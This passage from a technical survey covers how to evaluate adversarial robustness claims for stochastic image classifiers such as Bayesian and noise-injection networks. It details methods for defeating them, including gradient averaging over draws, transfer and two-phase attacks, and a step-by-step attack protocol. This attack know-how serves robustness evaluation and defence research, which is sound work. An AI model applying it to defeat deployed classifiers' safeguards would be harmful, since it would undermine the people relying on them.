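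Suppose the data do not constrain a weight, such as one attached to a pixel that is always black. With the usual random starting speeds, whose standard deviation is 1, and only a weak pull from the prior, the weight moves by about 0.02 per sample on the short paths and 0.5 on the longer ones. Over 100 samples, the short paths carry it about 0.02 × √100 = 0.2 from where it started. If the prior has a standard deviation of 1, the samples would all have nearly the same slope for that pixel, and their gradients would not cancel as the theorem predicts. If the prior's standard deviation were 0.04, the short paths would be long enough to cover its range.

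The benchmark is therefore strong evidence about HMC networks as researchers can train them in practice, but a weaker test of the theorem. The same reservation applies to the original experiments. For the larger networks whose gradients shrank as the number of samples grew, Bortolussi and colleagues list 10 steps of size 0.002 on MNIST, which again gives a total path of only 0.02.

The re-evaluation also covers only part of the literature, because Feng and colleagues could examine only papers with public code. They name two 2021 studies that reported robustness for variational networks but released no code. Uchendu and colleagues claimed a marginal improvement over deterministic networks, and Pang and colleagues claimed a surprising degree of robustness. Nobody can check the attacks used in these studies for the same errors, although the benchmark's attacks broke networks trained with one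 of the same inference methods.

The repository for the 2020 paper now directs readers to the 2022 paper's repository for an updated version of the code and experiments. Carbone and colleagues do not say in the notice whether the update responds to the criticism.

### BNNs trained on adversarial examples

The claims so far are about robustness as a by-product of Bayesian inference. *Adv-BNN* instead trains a BNN on adversarial examples generated during training, in the hope that random weights will make this training more effective. Its robustness could therefore come from the adversarial training, the Bayesian treatment of the weights, or both.

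The original evaluation used one random draw per attack step. In a 2019 comment on the paper, Zimmermann attacked the defence with gradients averaged over several posterior samples, and Feng and colleagues report that its robustness fell significantly. *Efficient Calculation of Adversarial Examples for Bayesian Neural Networks* also cites the comment as an example of a successful attack on BNNs.

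The plateau that *Adv-BNN* reported after about 20 steps does not contradict this, because an attack that uses one noisy draw per step and a fixed step size can level off well before it finds the best adversarial image.

Feng and colleagues add that any remaining robustness may come from the adversarial training alone. Testing this would require comparing the BNN with a deterministic network trained on adversarial examples in the same way, and attacking both equally hard. Uchendu and colleagues also combined BNNs with adversarial training and saw only small improvements. Doan and colleagues (2022) observed that training a BNN directly on adversarial examples can make its posterior collapse, so that the samples become nearly identical and the BNN behaves much like a single network.

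Feng and colleagues also object that these methods are no longer standard Bayesian inference. Variational inference approximates the posterior for a fixed dataset, but these methods train on images that change with the network's current weights. The cancellation theorem therefore does not apply directly.

Adversarial training can make a network robust without any cancellation between the gradients of sampled networks. In the black-pixel example, ordinary data do not determine the pixel's weight w₂. Changing the pixel by ε can lower the margin by ε|w₂|, so training on adversarial examples pushes w₂ towards zero. The slope along that pixel is then small in every sampled network, and an attacker gains nothing by attacking the samples separately.

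## Checking a claim that a stochastic model is robust

Feng and colleagues traced the failures in earlier BNN evaluations by reading the code. Evaluators can also check whether an attack has failed by looking for results that a working attack would not produce.

### Five signs of a failed attack

Athalye and colleagues listed five results that suggest obfuscated gradients. Randomness can hide each of them.

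**One-step attacks beat iterative ones.** Many small steps should do more damage than one large step, so the reverse suggests that the iterative attack is stuck. But a noisy gradient can weaken both attacks without changing their order. In the earlier example with μ/σ = 0.1, one FGSM step on a single draw moves the average pixel 8% of the way to the correct edge of the box, while PGD with one draw per step and α = ε/4 moves it 26% of the way. PGD still beats FGSM, as expected, even though an exact gradient would move every pixel all the way.

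**Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks.** A black-box attack doesn't use the target's gradients. A white-box attacker could run the same attack, so a white-box attack that does worse is weaker than it could be. On a stochastic model, however, noise can also make the black-box attack much less effective. Suppose a change to the image lowers the true class's expected probability by 0.01, and single draws vary with a standard deviation of 0.3. An attacker who compares one output before the change with one after it sees a drop only 51% of the time.

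**Unbounded attacks do not always succeed.** With pixel values between 0 and 1, ε = 0.5 is enough to turn every image the same uniform grey, and no model can then be right more than 10% of the time on ten equally common classes. An attack with a poor gradient can still pass this check because a large ε makes up for it. For example, an attack that achieves 8% of the possible movement moves an image as far at ε = 0.39 as a perfect attack does at ε = 8/255.

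**Random sampling finds adversarial examples.** Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points in the box. If a gradient attack failed, these points should not fool the model either. But in many dimensions, random points move the pixels only a little in their harmful directions. In the earlier example of a saturated 784-pixel model, the pixels had to move 90% of the way on average, and the best of 100,000 random points would move them about 9%. The model's randomness can also produce this sign by accident. If a model misclassifies an image on 1% of draws, 100,000 tries with a fresh draw each will yield about 1,000 apparent successes.

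**A larger ε does not help the attack.** A larger box contains the smaller one, so robust accuracy should fall markedly as ε grows. Noise can slow this fall without stopping it. With five draws per step, the robust accuracy of the stochastic defence in *DRIFT* falls from 82.0% at ε = 1/255 to 37.5% at 8/255, which looks like the expected drop. With 20 draws, it is only 18.5% at 8/255, so the five-draw attack overestimated robustness.

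### A defence that shows none of the signs

The signs are useful when they appear. In Carbone and colleagues' 2020 results, random changes did more damage than PGD to three of the four networks. This was enough to show that PGD was failing, even without inspecting the code.

Researchers have also concluded that a model without the signs does not rely on obfuscation. Athalye and colleagues had warned that their list of signs might not cover every case. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight papers that nevertheless use it as a checklist. The eight include the papers that introduced PNI, Learn2Perturb and WCA, three of the noise-based defences that Eustratiadis and colleagues weakened by smoothing the loss.

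Popovic and colleagues chose PNI as their counterexample, whose original paper reports none of the five signs. They trained ResNet-50 networks on adversarial examples from 100 ImageNet classes. Some networks had no noise, and others had noise in the weights or the activations. They then attacked the networks using ten-step PGD with five random restarts. Each step used either the loss gradient from one draw of the noise or the average gradient over 25 draws. The table gives accuracy at ε = 4/255.

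| Noise | Clean | PGD, one draw | PGD, 25 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | 50.9% | – |
| Weights, one strength per layer | 82.0% | 60.6% | 44.5% |
| Weights, one strength per channel | 82.5% | 60.4% | 42.6% |
| Weights, one strength per weight | 79.8% | 63.4% | 48.0% |
| Activations, one strength per layer | 82.1% | 55.1% | 42.6% |
| Activations, one strength per channel | 81.9% | 55.9% | 43.3% |

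The noise seemed to add 4 to 12 percentage points of robust accuracy against single-draw PGD, but the noisy networks did 3 to 8 points worse than the network without noise when the attack used the averaged gradient. The same pattern held at ε = 2/255 and for a vision transformer on all 1,000 classes. For the transformer, five draws per step were enough to turn a gain of up to four points into a loss of about one.

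Obfuscation therefore explains the apparent improvement over the noise-free network, but not all of the noisy networks' robustness. They still kept more than 40% accuracy, presumably because of their adversarial training. The restarts may have slightly disadvantaged them, since a model with random predictions can err by chance on any of the five runs. This cannot explain the gap between the two PGD columns, because both attacks used five restarts.

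One weakness of the counterexample is that Popovic and colleagues relied on the original paper for the claim that PNI shows none of the signs, and did not repeat the whole checklist on their own networks. Their results confirm only that PGD was a stronger attack than FGSM.

They recommend adding EOT to the checklist but caution that it may still miss some cases. PNI is one example, since smoothing the loss reduced its robustness much further than averaging over draws alone.

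A truly robust model should also show none of the signs. According to Athalye and colleagues, the original evaluation of Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training included all of these tests, and their own attacks did not contradict its claims. Finding no signs is therefore weak evidence of robustness. Suppose that half of new defences rely on obfuscation, that 60% of those show at least one sign, and that 5% of the others show one by accident. Finding a sign then raises the probability of obfuscation from 50% to 92%, but finding none only lowers it to 30%.

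### What a transfer test can show

A transfer test compares the white-box attack with adversarial examples made on a surrogate model. If the transferred examples are more effective, the white-box attack is failing, because it missed stronger examples within the same perturbation bound.

Athalye and colleagues found one failure this way. A defence that encodes each pixel as a string of ones and zeros had a reported robust accuracy of 80% when combined with adversarial training. Adversarial examples transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained network reduced its accuracy to 67%, and a white-box attack with a better gradient later reduced it to 30%. The transfer test showed that the reported accuracy was too high, but its own estimate was still 37 points above the white-box result.

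If the transferred examples do less damage than the direct attack, this says little about whether the model obfuscates its gradients, because the surrogate may have different weaknesses. Reddy, Pant and colleagues (2020), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness*, nevertheless treat such a result as evidence against obfuscation. One of their networks imitates the retina by sampling the image densely near a fixation point and sparsely elsewhere, and another combines crops of different sizes. Examples made on a standard ResNet did much less damage to these networks than PGD run on them directly. But the ResNet sees an evenly sampled image, so it may be a poor surrogate. Most of their tests kept the fixation points fixed, which made the model deterministic, but the same reasoning applies to a stochastic model.

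Reddy and colleagues also report 0% accuracy at ε = 0.5 on 100 classes. This check is easy to pass, because a perturbation of that size can turn every image grey, which would leave accuracy at most about 1%.

A negative transfer test is more informative if the evaluator shows that the surrogate can expose the suspected weakness. For a dropout network, for example, the evaluator can run a control on a copy with its logits multiplied by 100. If PGD fails on the copy because of saturation but transferred examples fool it, the surrogate can reveal that kind of failure. The surrogate should also be as similar to the target as possible. For a BNN that still looks robust at a larger ε, Feng and colleagues recommend attacking a deterministic network built from the posterior's parameters, or several fixed posterior samples.

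### The worst case for each image

An evaluator who runs several attacks could report the lowest robust accuracy that any one of them achieved. Athalye and colleagues recommend taking the best attack for each image instead. Let c_a(x_i) be 1 if the model is still right on image i after attack a, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_a c_a(x_i) \;\le\; \min_a \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_a(x_i)$$

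The left side is the worst case per image, which counts an image as robust only if every attack fails on it. Suppose a model classifies 100 clean images correctly, PGD fools it on 30, transfer fools it on 25, and both fool it on 10 of the same images. PGD, the better attack, gives a robust accuracy of 70% on its own. Together the two attacks fool the model on 45 images, so the worst case per image is 55%.

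A two-phase attack can lower the measured robust accuracy further, because it can find adversarial examples that neither attack finds alone. In the earlier example with two posterior samples, PGD and transfer both failed, so taking the worse of the two results would count the image as robust, but starting PGD from a partly moved image caused a misclassification.

The two-phase attack does not replace PGD from the original image, because a transferred example is sometimes the worse starting point.

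### A defence trained to separate gradients

For each prediction, the defence in *DRIFT* (2025) chooses one of four small filters at random and puts it in front of an ordinary classifier. Training pushes the filters' gradients towards being perpendicular, so that an attack on one filter transfers poorly to the others.

This training also means that a few random draws estimate the average gradient poorly, so the number of draws matters more than usual. In the main comparison, a vision transformer keeps 56.7% accuracy under an EOT attack at ε = 4/255. An appendix reports that the same model's accuracy is 57.6% with five draws per step, 44.4% with 10 and 38.6% with 20. The main result therefore overstates the model's accuracy under attack by at least 18 points.

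The still higher figure emphasised in the text, 64.2%, comes from an attack that also ignores the filters when it computes gradients. Ignoring a step helps when the step has no useful derivative, but these filters are differentiable, so ignoring them mainly makes the gradient less accurate.

An attacker can compute the exact average with one pass through each of the four filters, so random draws are unnecessary. Five random draws include all four filters only 23% of the time. None of the attacks the paper lists uses this exact average.

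Perpendicular gradients also give limited protection against such an attack. If four gradients are perpendicular and equally long, their average has a cosine of 0.5 with each. A small step along the average therefore raises each filter's loss half as fast as an equally small step along that filter's own gradient. The paper's transfer test used examples made on one filter and tried on another. Accuracy ranged from 42.5% to 77.3%, so single-filter attacks transfer poorly, but the test does not show whether one image could fool all four filters.

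Adaptive PGD reduced a ResNet's accuracy to 3.7% when the model was trained without the terms that separate the gradients, and to 53.8% when it was trained with them. Those terms also make the attacker's gradient estimate noisier, so part of the improvement may come from a weaker attack.

To rule out obfuscation, the paper compares the computed gradient with finite differences. It shifts the image slightly along a random direction, measures the change in loss, and compares the resulting slope with the slope the gradient predicts. The median difference between the two slopes is 0.005 to 0.008, depending on the size of the shift, and the paper treats this as small. But the median gradient has a length of only 1.67 over about 150,000 pixel values, at this network's usual input size. A gradient of that length typically has a slope of about 0.004 along a random direction, so even a computed gradient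 of exactly zero could have passed the check.

The check also used the same random draws for both slopes, so it could not detect a gradient that is right for those draws but wrong for new ones.

### A defence with random oscillators

In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) test a network whose units behave like coupled oscillators with random starting states. They pretrain it to predict one altered view of an image from another, and never train it on adversarial examples. It classifies 86.8% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly.

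Their main test is the randomised version of AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. It runs two forms of PGD that adjust their own step size. The table gives robust accuracy at ε = 8/255, with five restarts for the PGD runs. Square is the query-based attack described earlier.

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps, 5 draws per step | 79.8% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 5 draws per step | 76.1% |
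| AutoAttack, 20 draws per step | 76.6% |
| Square | 81.8% |
| Transfer from a ResNet-50 | 70.6% |

Habibi and colleagues note that Square did less damage than AutoAttack, as expected if the gradients were informative. But the transferred examples did more damage than either white-box attack, which is one of the five signs. This is a strong warning, because an ordinary network is usually a poor surrogate for a robust one. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that a better adaptive attack might lower the accuracy further, but they still report 76.6% as their headline figure.

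They compare that figure with 71.3% for the best earlier stochastic defence under the same protocol. The transfer result is already below 71.3%, although the earlier defence was not tested against the same transfer attack. If the AutoAttack and transfer results came from the same network, the share of images it classified correctly under both attacks would be between 60.4% and 70.6%, depending on how many images it misclassified under both.

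The effect of pretraining is also suspicious. Without pretraining, accuracy was 65.0% under AutoAttack and 67.1% under the transfer attack, which is the expected order. Pretraining raised accuracy by 11.7 points under AutoAttack but by only 3.5 under the transfer attack. Some of the improvement under AutoAttack may therefore come from gradients that are less useful to the attacker.

Noise is probably not the main cause, because a version with fixed starting states and slightly different training settings scored 76.8%. More draws would not strengthen an attack on that version. An evaluator could attack it with exact gradients, check it for saturation, and use it as the surrogate in a two-phase attack on the random version.

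Accuracy under PGD fell steadily as the number of steps grew from 10 to 100, which Habibi and colleagues consider consistent with informative gradients. But the last 50 steps lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points. It levelled off well above the transfer result, so an attack can improve with more steps and still miss many adversarial examples.

The table summarises what the tests in these two papers can and cannot detect.

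| Test | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| More steps | An attack that stopped too early | A gradient that is misleading at every step |
| More draws | Sampling noise | Saturation, exact cancellation, a rugged loss |
| Finite differences on the same draws | Coding errors, missing derivatives | Sampling noise, a correct gradient that leads nowhere |
| Square | Uninformative gradients | The same problem when noise also misleads the queries |
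| Transfer | Weaknesses shared with the surrogate | Weaknesses that the surrogate lacks |

### A protocol

The following order puts the cheap checks first and repairs the gradient before any attack depends on it.

1. **Correct the gradient.** Attack the prediction that the model actually makes, which for a BNN means the loss of the mean prediction. Freeze the normalisation layers but leave the random components on. If the model has only a few random states, average over all of them. An error here weakens every later attack that uses the target's gradient.
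2. **Measure the gradients.** Record their lengths, exact zeros and similarity between draws throughout the attack, because each cause of a small gradient needs a different repair. Check finite differences along the gradient itself. The slope there equals the gradient's full length, so an error is much easier to see than along a random direction.
3. **Increase the steps and the draws.** Continue until accuracy stops falling, then try 100 times as many draws on a small subset of images, because accuracy can level off while the estimated gradient is still mostly noise. High cost is no reason to stop early, since Athalye and colleagues point out that making an attack slower does not make a model more robust.
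4. **Increase ε.** Robust accuracy should fall to chance or below by ε = 0.5. If it doesn't, the attack is certainly failing, because a grey image would do better. Intermediate values show whether the fall is unusually slow compared with that of an ordinary network.
5. **Attack a surrogate.** Use the target with its randomness switched off, a few fixed samples, and a separately trained network. If the target had adversarial training, the separate network should too. This costs little and can expose a failure of the white-box attack.
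6. **Run a two-phase attack.** Start PGD on the target from each transferred example, and also from the original image and random points with the same number of gradient computations. Some images may fall only to a warm start, and the equal budgets show whether the starting point made the difference.
7. **Run a gradient-free attack.** Square or a genetic algorithm can succeed where all gradients are useless. Average several draws for each query. With a standard deviation of 0.3 per draw, detecting a change of 0.1 in the true class's probability with 95% reliability takes about 50 draws on each side of the comparison. A change of 0.01 takes about 5,000, so an attack that makes large changes has an advantage.
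8. **Take the worst case for each image.** Different attacks fool the model on different images, and the best single attack understates the combined damage. Compare all the candidates for an image on the same set of draws and keep the one with the highest loss.
9. **Score that candidate once on new draws.** Use the model's own prediction rule and a large number of draws if it averages. Scoring every candidate separately would give a noisy model many chances to err. If each score had a 2% chance of a false success, ten attacks would produce at least one for 18% of robust images.
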